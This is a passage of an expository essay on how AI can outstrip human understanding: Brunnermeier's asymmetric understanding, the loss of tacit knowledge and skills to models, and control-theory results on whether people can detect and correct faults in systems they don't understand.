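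Whether he is right depends on the question, as it did with aspirin. If the question is only whether the theorem is true, a verified proof settles it, and an engineer can use the theorem in a calculation as safely as any other. But mathematicians also want to know whether the theorem would still hold under a weaker assumption, and which other problems the same idea might solve. To find out, they would have to ask the AI each time or start from scratch. Bird's forgotten discovery would be easier to build on, because its author understood it and a reader who finds the paper can expect to understand it too.

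### Asymmetric understanding

An AI system can be hard to understand without understanding anyone. Brunnermeier is more concerned about asymmetric understanding, in which one party can anticipate how a second will respond, while the second systematically misreads the first. He defines it for a given class of questions. The first party's model of the second must pass his test for understanding when it predicts responses to the relevant situations and interventions, and the second party's best available model of the first must fail the same test.

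Asymmetric understanding goes beyond one party having more information. A used-car dealer may know that the gearbox is failing when the buyer doesn't, but the buyer would easily understand this if told, and she can ask for a warranty that covers the gearbox. Under asymmetric understanding, the AI's reasons don't translate into any terms a person has, so she wouldn't know what to ask for.

Brunnermeier gives two reasons why AI might have this advantage. Language models learn from an enormous amount of writing in which people describe and explain themselves, and people have nothing comparable about the models. AI systems can also find strategies that no person has demonstrated. AlphaGo first learned from expert games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and surpassed the earlier system after three days. People still have local,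 private and tacit knowledge that no training data contain, and Brunnermeier does not claim that AI knows everything people know.

A black box doesn't have this advantage just because people can't understand it. An erratic program that nobody can predict understands nothing itself, and if two trading programs can't understand each other, neither has the advantage.

Brunnermeier's main example is AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol in March 2016, which commentators first took for a mistake. He holds that both halves of his definition were true at that moment, because AlphaGo understood the game and the experts, using their best model, misread the move. The asymmetry disappeared when the commentators later worked out the move's logic.

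The AlphaGo example fits his definition less well than he suggests. The definition requires AlphaGo to understand how its opponent would respond, which isn't the same as understanding Go. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had treated as very unlikely, and AlphaGo then played badly and lost. A program can be the stronger player without being especially good at predicting its opponent.

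The experts' eventual understanding of AlphaGo's move is encouraging, but Go made it easier to achieve. The rules were fixed, the record of the game was complete, and thousands of skilled players had an interest in studying the position. They could also take as long as they liked, while Lee had to respond during the game. Understanding that one move also did not mean that they could predict AlphaGo's next surprise. A bond trader trying to understand a rival AI's trades would not have the complete record, and the AI might have changed its strategy by the time she succeeded.

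### Are people any easier to understand?

The economist Raghuram Rajan responded to the paper at the same symposium in *Discussion of Brunnermeier's “Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance”*. He asked whether people are really less prone than AI to making unexplained decisions and pursuing the wrong goals. He also questioned whether asymmetric understanding would make a difference in kind, since the world and the people in it are already very complicated.

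Rajan also listed how finance copes with these problems now. Lenders who can't explain a borrower's behavior ask for collateral. Owners make managers invest their own money, and supervisors watch them both. Regulators limit how large a firm can grow and how much it can borrow, and they rely on competition among varied participants. Most of these protections work even if no one understands why people act as they do. For example, if a bank lends 80 against collateral worth 100 and the borrower stops paying for any reason, the bank gets its money back as long as the collateral has lost no more than a fifth of its value.

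This is a strong argument that trust doesn't always require insight into the other party, but it depends on the future being roughly like the past. Suppose the bank lends 80 against collateral worth 100 because such collateral has never lost more than 15 percent of its value before a bank could sell it. If AI traders behave in a new way and prices fall by 30 percent, the bank will recover only 70. Brunnermeier's answer on people also relies on past experience. Centuries of experience have taught us how much detail a model of human behavior needs for a given question, but we have no such experience with AI agents. That could change if AI systems stay stable for long enough to study.

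Rajan also questioned whether the contest will be between humans and AI, or between humans with AI on both sides. A central bank could use its own AI to anticipate what traders' AI systems will do. If the two systems are about equally good, neither side has the one-way advantage that Brunnermeier describes. AI systems also may not think alike. Rajan asked three chatbots to rewrite "Mary had a little lamb" more elegantly. Two wrote verses with quite different wording, and the third answered in prose. This is weak evidence about how the systems would trade, but Rajan also cites research which finds that differences in how AI systems are built and trained make them less coordinated.

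Giving everyone an AI would help most with the asymmetry between institutions, but it wouldn't necessarily help the official who has to act on her own system's advice. Suppose the system tells her that traders are preparing for a rate cut and that she should announce a smaller one. If she can ask what evidence would show the advice is wrong, and then look for it, she is relying on the system much as Hardwig's patient relies on her doctor. If she can only accept or reject the advice, the part of the model that nobody at the bank understands is now in her own office instead of the traders'.

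Brunnermeier presents his scenario as an extreme one to prepare for, and expects the benefits of AI to outweigh its dangers. He wants researchers to measure asymmetric understanding separately for each domain. They could start by asking officials and an AI system to predict each other's decisions in a few hundred cases, then change the rules and ask again. To test Rajan's suggestion, they could give half the officials an AI assistant and see whether those officials got better at predicting the other system, and whether they could tell when their own assistant was wrong.

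## Practical knowledge absorbed into models and lost to practitioners

Grid engineers and benefit caseworkers know many things that aren't in any manual. While they are still in the job, colleagues can learn from them by asking or watching. If an AI model learns to do their work and nobody replaces them when they retire, the organisation may keep performing well while its staff know less and less about how it does so.

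### Why written instructions aren't enough

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know and use but can't fully state. "We can know more than we can tell", he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). People pick out a familiar face in a crowd without being able to say how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he used the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side. For a given lean, the curve needed to stay balanced is a quarter as sharp at twice the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it wouldn't keep a beginner upright.

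Much of what Scott called metis is tacit in this sense. People mostly pass it on by working together, so a generation without practice can be enough to end it. Polanyi's example was Stradivarius, whose violins nobody had managed to reproduce with microscopes and chemistry. (Violinists in more recent blind tests have tended to prefer new instruments, so he might have chosen a better one.)

The sociologist Harry Collins found a clearer case in physics. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that worked at ordinary air pressure. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed scientists at British laboratories that were trying to copy it. No laboratory succeeded with published articles alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in personal contact with one that already had a working laser. Talking to somebody who knew a lot about the laser but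 had never built one didn't help.

Some of the missing knowledge concerned details that nobody knew were important. Collins later described how the laser worked only if one of its wires was short. Scientists who copied the layout of a working machine got a short wire without thinking about it, while others could follow the same circuit diagram, arrange the parts differently and end up with a laser that didn't work. Once physicists understood why the wire's length mattered, they could specify it in the instructions. Tacit knowledge can therefore become explicit, but only after somebody finds out what it is.

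### Nuclear weapons and Fogbank

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked what would happen if people stopped practising a skill altogether. They interviewed American weapons designers, who had detailed computer programs that simulated explosions but needed judgement to decide when to believe them. The designers had acquired this judgement from older colleagues and by comparing predictions with real tests, which the United States stopped in 1992. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if designing also stopped, the judgement could die out with the people who had it. A later government would then have to partly reinvent the bomb, even if it had all the documents.

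They pointed out that copying the bomb had never been easy. The original American project took about three years. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs but still took four years after the war. Britain took about five, although some of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. This is only rough evidence, because each country also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, which takes years no matter how much the designers know.

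The American government lost the ability to make a classified material code-named Fogbank, which is used in the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. A plant in Tennessee made Fogbank until 1989. About a decade later, the government decided to refurbish the warheads and needed more. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. The agency spent 69 million dollars on the problem, and the refurbishment programme fell at least a year behind.

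Better records might not have solved the problem. According to a 2009 account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the new Fogbank at first didn't match the old. Engineers eventually found that modern cleaning was removing an essential impurity from one of the raw materials. The original workers hadn't known the impurity was essential, so they couldn't have told anyone.

### How a skill could move from people to a model

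A model can learn a skill from recorded examples without anyone first putting it into words. This gives organisations a way to preserve tacit knowledge, which the Tennessee plant lacked, but it may also give them less reason to keep the practitioners who have that knowledge.

Suppose the experienced caseworkers at a benefits agency can tell from a file whether a claimant's irregular earnings are likely to last. The agency trains a model on their files and decisions. New caseworkers follow the model's suggestions and decide well from their first month, so the agency needs fewer of them, and those it hires get little practice judging files themselves. After the experienced caseworkers retire, employers start paying many workers by the day, and the files no longer resemble the ones the model was trained on. The model's suggestions may still be right, but no one left at the agency can judge that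 by reading a file.

This would happen slowly. Suppose the agency has 100 experts, of whom five retire each year, and it used to train five replacements. With the model, it hires half as many beginners and only half of those become experts, so it gains 1.25 experts a year. It has 62 or 63 experts after ten years and 25 after twenty, when the original 100 have all retired. Its decisions needn't get worse during this time, so there may be no obvious moment to intervene.

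Researchers have studied most of these steps, but in different occupations, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### What models pick up from experts

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company. The agents, mostly in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. The company gave some of them an AI assistant, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant suggested replies and was built on GPT-3, a language model several generations behind today's. Its developer trained it on past chats labelled by outcome and gave extra weight to those by top performers.

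Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 percent and the most skilled fifth hardly at all, and weaker agents seemed to start writing more like stronger ones. We would expect this pattern if the model had learned the best agents' habits, including ones they couldn't easily have described, such as when to ask another question before offering a solution. But the gains may also have come from the assistant's links to technical documents or from help with writing English. The company assigned early access at random only in a pilot with about 50 people, which gave similar results.

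*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a newer field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found less benefit. AI improved how agents dealt with customers but not how well they solved problems, and it disrupted the work of the best agents. Models may learn an expert's manner more easily than her ability to diagnose problems.

The most skilled agents in the earlier study accepted more and more of the model's suggestions over time, although their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that if these agents stop thinking of their own solutions, later versions of the model, which also learn from their chats, will have fewer new solutions to learn. The researchers saw no decline in the model, but the study covered only the first months of use.

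### Experienced doctors without their AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń et al., 2025) examined whether doctors who had used such a system became worse at working without it.

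*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study of colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced it. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after (145 of 648). The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the difference. The review calls the finding an early signal.

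A Norwegian trial didn't find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of procedures before using AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI, then down to 36.3 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was about the same as their first.

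Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have got into the habit of searching less carefully, which is easier to reverse than losing the ability to recognise an adenoma.

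The Norwegian trial could also have missed a moderate decline. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with anything from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed. The Polish estimate of 31 percent lower odds is just outside that range, but it is for a different kind of finding. Three of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after a clinic introduced AI. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

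### People who haven't learned the skill yet

The evidence on learners is stronger because researchers have run randomised experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks with Trio, a Python code library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

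The programmers who had used AI scored about 4 points lower on a 27-point quiz, and on average they weren't significantly faster at the tasks. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would most need if their job were to check an AI's code. The typical programmer without AI had run into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI.

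How people used the assistant made a large difference. The four who had it write all the code were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and scored 39 percent on the quiz. The seven who only asked it to explain concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to work, so the difference may partly reflect who was more interested in learning.

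The experiment took about an hour, and the participants had no particular reason to care about Trio afterwards. More than half had been programming for at least seven years. The results therefore apply to programmers learning a new tool, and only indirectly to people learning to program.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a longer experiment by Autor and colleagues, who gave patent lawyers AI for three months. The AI improved their drafts. On a later task without AI, the senior lawyers who had used it did better than a control group, but the juniors on average did not. Juniors who had used AI were more likely than those in the control group to score either well or poorly. The researchers took this to mean that AI had helped some juniors learn faster while others had let it do the work. An employer who saw only the assisted drafts couldn't have told these two groups apart.

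### Fewer beginners

People also need a job to learn most practical skills. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks employment using American payroll records that cover between 3.5 and 5 million people each month. It finds no widespread loss of jobs. But between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Employment of this age group in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others.

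There is no comparable gap among experienced workers. Most of the shortfall comes from employers hiring fewer young people, not from young people losing their jobs. It is concentrated in occupations where AI mostly does tasks for people instead of helping with them. The researchers suggest that AI may replace the codified knowledge that graduates bring from university but complement the tacit knowledge that comes with experience. If they are right, employers are cutting the jobs in which young people used to acquire tacit knowledge.

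Economists dispute whether AI is the cause. As soon as the first version of the study came out in August 2025, critics pointed to the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and to technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic (Fortune, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains when they exclude technology companies or adjust for interest rates, and that it kept widening long after rates had peaked. But they acknowledge that exposed and unexposed occupations had sometimes diverged before ChatGPT. The gap also shrinks when they account for the education an occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys. They present the figures as a description, not as an estimate of what AI has caused.

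SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out on November 30 of that year, so any decline that began much earlier must have had another cause.

The cause of a drop in beginner hiring mainly affects how long the resulting shortage of experts will last. A profession that hires few beginners for four years because of high interest rates will have fewer experts in ten years, but it can start hiring again when rates fall. If AI does the beginners' work more cheaply, employers may have no reason to start again.

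Trainees can also lose opportunities to practice even if they keep their jobs. Yao cites Matthew Beane's research on surgical robots, which let the expert surgeon control the procedure from a console. The surgeon needed less help from the trainee, and the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working. Some trainees found other ways to learn.

### When it matters that people lose a skill

People have given up many skills without regretting it. Most engineers today can't calculate quickly with logarithm tables, and they don't need to, because calculators are cheap and anyone can check one against another. But people can easily misjudge which skills are dispensable. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when GPS seemed to have replaced it. The academy brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack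 GPS. Reviving it was fairly easy because the method was in textbooks and other sailors still practised it.

In other cases, people still need the skill, but only a model has it. The support company's assistant may contain the habits of agents who have since left, and the company can pass those habits on to thousands of new agents, although nobody could write them down. This is much better than losing them, but it is unclear whether anyone can tell when they stop working. A customer who still can't log in will say so within minutes. But if the benefits agency's model wrongly predicts that a claimant's earnings will last, the agency may never find out, because she may not appeal. When results are slow or hard to see, checking a model usually requires someone who can recognise a good decision.

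A skill can also disappear from both people and models. A model can only learn what is in its data. If the Tennessee plant had trained one on its production records, the model might have learned the right temperatures and timings, but it couldn't have learned about an impurity nobody had measured. Companies also switch models off, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3 models in January 2024. An agency that loses its model can train another on old files. But if staff accepted most of the decisions in those files from the previous model, the new model will learn the old one's mistakes along with the experts' skill.

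While conditions stay the same, an overseer may not notice any difference between these situations, because the work gets done. Go shows what can happen when conditions change while people still have the skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) describes a program trained to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, mostly by surrounding a group of stones in a way that KataGo misjudged. Good human players could see the danger on the board, and one of the researchers learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help. If nobody could read a Go board any more, people would still have known from the losses that something was wrong, but finding out what would have been much harder.

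### Learning from the model

Go also provides some of the best evidence that a model can improve human skill. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021, using a strong Go program to compare each move with the one it would have played. The quality of human moves had changed little for decades, but it rose after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also made more good moves that nobody had tried before in the same position. A player who memorised the program's openings would do well on this measure, so some of the improvement may be imitation. But players couldn't consult a program during these games, so they had to rely on what they had learned.

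Yao describes research by Gaessler and Piezunka, which found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year. Most of the gains went to weaker players.

The support agents seem to have learned from their assistant, too. When it broke down for a few minutes or hours, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. These estimates measure only speed, and they are noisy because breakdowns were rare. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies without it than doctors who had trained without AI. This is weak evidence because the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors.

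How much people relied on AI does not easily explain both these results and those of the programming experiment. Programmers who let the assistant do everything learned little, yet the support agents who improved were the ones who had followed the AI's suggestions most closely. The difference may be in what each group saw afterwards. An agent who sends a suggested question sees how the customer responds and can remember it for the next chat, while a programmer who pastes in code that works straight away learns only that it works.

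Learning also depends on how much of the work the tool leaves to the learner. In a study of high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, which Yao summarises, students with an ordinary ChatGPT interface got 48 percent better grades on practice problems but 17 percent worse grades on an exam without AI. Students with a version that gave hints also did better in practice, and they didn't do worse on the exam.

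Yao's own study suggests that occasions such as students' exams and professional Go tournaments help to identify people who have really learned. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, but inferred it from signs such as solving more problems on the first attempt. Among most users, stronger signs of AI use after the release of ChatGPT were associated with slightly slower improvement. Among those who had also qualified for major in-person contests that ban AI, there was no clear relationship. Yao thinks the qualifying rounds admitted people who had used AI to help them practise and excluded those who had used it instead of practising. If so, the contests help to identify skilled programmers but may not help programmers become skilled.

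Working with AI can also make tacit knowledge explicit. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft. Many described learning new skills from AI and writing down standards and background knowledge they had kept in their heads, so that AI agents could use them. A new colleague could read these instructions too. But the instructions will leave out whatever the developers can't put into words or, like the workers who made Fogbank, don't know they depend on.

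Regular practice without AI may not be enough to preserve a skill. The Polish doctors still did many colonoscopies unaided, and their detection rate fell anyway. A Go player who makes a bad move often loses the game, but a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out, and the patient may not fall ill for years. To preserve the skill, clinics would probably have to tell doctors what they had missed, for instance by having a colleague or the AI review the recordings.

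The benefits agency could do this by having new caseworkers judge one claim in ten before they see the model's suggestion, and telling them a few months later what the claimant actually earned. They would get the practice and feedback that their older colleagues had. The agency could also regularly compare the model with people who judge files independently, which could help it notice that employers' pay practices had changed. But this would make every tenth claim slower and more expensive to process, and for years the comparison might show only that the model was better. An agency under pressure to cut its costs per claim would find it hard to defend the expense while the model was still performing well.

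## Whether correcting a system requires understanding it

An agency whose staff can no longer judge a claim themselves may still be able to fix a bad model, for example by going back to last year's version or hiring another contractor. Such cases are possible counterexamples to the view that people can't correct what they don't understand, so it helps to separate the things correction involves.

| Step | What somebody has to know | An agency that refuses people with holiday pay |
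|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | What a bad outcome looks like and where to look for it | A sample of refusals contains many people with low earnings |
| Diagnose it | Which part of the system produces the outcome | The model treats one large payment as a raise |
| Choose a change | What the system would do after the change | Ignoring large payments would help these people, but might hide real raises |
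| Carry it out | Who has the power to make the change, and how | The ministry orders the contractor to retrain the model |
| Check the result | What would have happened without the change | The next sample has fewer wrong refusals than offices with the old model |

Diagnosing the fault and choosing a change most obviously require knowing-why. By contrast, a payslip is enough to show that a refusal was wrong, and carrying out a change depends more on power than on understanding. But control theory, the mathematics of steering systems, shows that detecting a fault can also depend on knowing how the system works.

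### When every published figure improves

The engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced the concept of observability in 1960. A system is observable if someone who knows its rules can work out its internal state from its outputs. Gilbert (1963) pointed out that an unobservable system can behave in ways that no measurement of its outputs will reveal.

Suppose a benefits agency has 10,000 people waiting for a decision. There are also 100 people whom it has wrongly refused and who never appealed. Each month the number waiting shrinks by 10 percent and the number wrongly refused grows by 10 percent. The agency publishes only the number waiting. If $h$ is the hidden number and $w$ the number waiting, then

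$$\begin{pmatrix} h_{k+1} \\ w_{k+1} \end{pmatrix} = A \begin{pmatrix} h_k \\ w_k \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad y_k = C \begin{pmatrix} h_k \\ w_k \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $y$ is the published figure. Kalman's test puts $C$, which shows how this month's figure depends on the two numbers, on top of $CA$, which shows the same for next month's figure:

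$$\begin{pmatrix} C \\ CA \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom row is 0.9 times the top row, so this observability matrix has only one independent row (rank 1), and working out two unknown numbers takes two independent rows. Publishing the figure for more months doesn't help, because each new row is another multiple of the first.

After 50 months, 52 people are waiting and 11,739 have been wrongly refused, about 117 times as many as at the start. Every published figure was accurate and better than the one before. A machine-learning model of any size trained only on these figures would also miss the wrongful refusals. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) proved a general version of this for linear systems. A record of inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is both observable and controllable, where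 controllable means that the inputs can bring it to any desired state.

Now suppose that a household survey counts everyone who is entitled to the benefit but isn't receiving it, whatever the reason. It measures the sum of the two numbers, so $C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ and the observability matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

which has rank 2. The survey finds 10,100 people in the first month and 9,110 in the second. If all of them had been waiting for a decision, the second figure would have been 9,090. Each hidden person in the first month adds 0.2 to the difference, so the extra 20 means that there were 100 of them.

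The total falls for 23 months before it starts to rise, so anyone who looked only at the trend would see almost two years of progress. To find the problem after two surveys, the agency would need to know both growth rates. It would also need very accurate surveys, since an error of 20 in the second one would change the estimate from 100 to 0 or 200. The agency could avoid the mathematics by rechecking a sample of refusals, but someone would first have to suspect a problem.

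### Enough responses and enough information

Someone who detects a problem also needs a suitable response. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby expressed this as the law of requisite variety. Suppose a regulator sees which disturbance has hit a system and picks a response, and the disturbance and response together determine the outcome. If the same response never leads to the same outcome for two different disturbances, each response can turn only one disturbance into any given outcome. Eight responses can therefore turn at most eight disturbances into that outcome. With 64 possible disturbances, at least $64/8 = 8$ different outcomes will remain. In bits (base-2 logarithms), that is 6 for the disturbances minus 3 for the responses, or at least 3 for the outcomes.

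The law sets only a minimum, so a regulator with 64 responses will still fail if it picks the wrong ones. The condition about repeated outcomes also matters because many systems absorb some disturbances by themselves. If each response led to the same outcome for up to four disturbances, two outcomes could be enough. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* warns that a popular version of the law, which requires at least as many responses as disturbances, ignores this. Its example is a bacterium that survives in a complicated environment although it can only increase or decrease its movement.

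A minister who can only leave an AI system on or switch it off has two responses. Under Ashby's condition, 64 kinds of failure would leave at least 32 different outcomes. But if switching the system off always leads to the same acceptable fallback, such as officials processing claims by hand, the condition doesn't hold and one response covers every failure. The minister then needs a working fallback more than an understanding of the failures.

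Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, derived a related limit on how much a controller can reduce the uncertainty about a system's state. They measured this uncertainty as entropy, also in bits. If $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the largest reduction possible without observing the system, and $I$ is the information the controller gains by observing it, then the reduction with observation satisfies

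$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I$$

Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, which is one bit of uncertainty, and a controller can flip it or leave it alone. Without a sensor, the controller can't make either position more likely. With a perfect sensor, it gains one bit and can always make sure the switch ends up off. With a sensor that is wrong a tenth of the time, it gains about 0.53 bits, and 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. But a button that turned the switch off from either position would make the sensor unnecessary, and Touchette and Lloyd note that actions of this kind need no information.

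A more capable AI is still subject to such limits. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) explains that related bounds on how well feedback can suppress disturbances also hold for controllers based on machine learning. However, having information in this sense requires much less than understanding the system. The sensor on the switch supplies the bit the controller needs without any model of what the switch does.

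### Whether a good regulator needs a model

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed that a model is necessary too. They counted a regulator as successful if it keeps outcomes as uniform as possible, measured by entropy. Suppose that in one state of the system, a regulator sometimes picks a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. It could make outcomes more uniform by always producing whichever outcome is more common overall, so it isn't the best possible regulator. The best regulator must therefore produce a single outcome in each state. If several responses lead to that outcome, it can use just one of them and do equally well.

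The theorem shows that the simplest optimal regulator's response depends only on the state of the system. Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model because its responses correspond to the system's states. They accepted that other regulators could do equally well without being models, but considered them unnecessarily complex.

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) calls the title of Conant and Ashby's paper, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System", perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematical paper. A device that only repeats the state it receives would count as a model of the system. The proof also assumes the regulator observes the system's exact state, so it has nothing to infer. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagined a city where garbage tends to pile up. A regulator that did nothing would qualify as good, because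 the streets would reliably be full of garbage. Another commenter replied that Conant and Ashby had meant by "good" only that a regulator keeps outcomes regular. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it makes the theorem much less useful for correction, because correcting a system means improving its outcomes, and regular outcomes can still be bad.

Wentworth proved a stronger result under four conditions. The regulator must make optimal decisions. It must receive information at two times and carry the earlier information forward. Storing information must carry a penalty, so that the regulator keeps as little as possible. Finally, the problems it might face, which depend on the later information, must be varied enough that any difference in what it should believe about the system would matter for at least one of them.

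For example, suppose an engineer on a grid's evening shift has to leave a short note for the night shift, which won't see the evening's readings. She doesn't know which fault will occur overnight. If any difference in the likely condition of the grid could change the best response to some fault, the night shift can respond optimally only if the note contains everything the readings imply about that condition. Wentworth showed that the shortest such note is equivalent to a list of how probable each state of the grid is, given the readings. Such a list can reasonably be called a model of the grid, although few real regulators make optimal decisions.

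Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) showed in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having a model. This holds even for simple artificial creatures that seem to work without one, so the interpretation is weak evidence of what is inside the agent.

### What capable agents must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, don't require optimal decisions. They consider an environment with a limited number of states and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. An agent receives goals that may involve up to $n$ steps in sequence. For each goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. From the agent's choices alone, Richens and colleagues can then estimate every one of these probabilities.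 If the true value is $P$ and the estimate is $\hat{P}$, then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an agent is only half as likely to succeed as the best one on goals of up to 101 steps, the estimate for an event with a true probability of 0.5 is off by at most 0.1.

The method is to give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which it pursues. Suppose an agent managing a power grid can repeatedly start an unreliable plant. One could offer it two goals, at most 70 successful starts in 100 attempts or more than 70, and then repeat the choice with other thresholds. A good agent will switch goals at around the number of successes it should expect, so its choices reveal how reliable the plant is.

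Richens and colleagues also proved that agents that pursue only immediate results don't need such a model. In experiments with 20 states and five actions, they recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. The original proof assumed the agent can see the whole state of its environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't.

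"World model" here means only a set of probabilities for what follows each action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers also use the term for video generators and learned simulators, among other things. A world model in the narrow sense doesn't have to include all the relevant causes. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can be optimal for every goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two variables that change together causes the other. It would need to know this to adapt to a changed environment, and overseers often ask about such changes.

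### Whose model is it?

If any of these results requires a model, the model must be in the regulator. When engineers balance a grid by hand, we can infer that they have learned something about how it behaves, but when an AI does it, we can infer this only about the AI. The engineers may have learned nothing, and the theorems apply whether or not they are present.

Richens and colleagues hope that people can extract these models and use them to make AI safer. This could help, but a model can be too large for a person to read. Their test environment had at most 2,000 probabilities to estimate, which a patient person could read through. A grid with 100 lines, each either in service or not, has more than $10^{30}$ possible states, even ignoring how much power is flowing. The engineers would need another program to query the model and summarise the answers. The grid would then be legible to them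 for the questions this program answers well, if they could check it.

The theorem by Richens and colleagues applies only to agents that do well at many different goals over many steps. Someone who regulates an AI only to stop one kind of harm has a much easier task, so the theorem does not imply that they must have a model of the AI.

### Correcting without understanding

A thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets too cold, whether the cause is frost or an open window. Conant and Ashby called this error-controlled regulation and considered it inferior, because the error has to occur before the regulator can respond. They compared it with how a cow's body responds to a stream of icy air. A centre in the cow's brain makes the body produce more heat when the blood cools. But the skin senses the cold air and the body responds before the blood has cooled, so the temperature in the brain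 rises at first. An agency that corrects payments only when claimants complain works like the thermostat, and will always have some wrong payments.

The strict claim that people can correct only what they understand is false, because people have corrected systems without anyone knowing why the correction worked. The thermostat is a weak counterexample, since a defender of the claim could answer that its designer knew that heaters warm rooms. Connected to an air conditioner instead, it would make a cold room colder. Scurvy is a stronger one. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tried six treatments on twelve sailors with scurvy, and the two who received oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The Royal Navy began to issue lemon juice to its fleet in 1795, and scurvy became rare there more than a century before chemists identified vitamin C.

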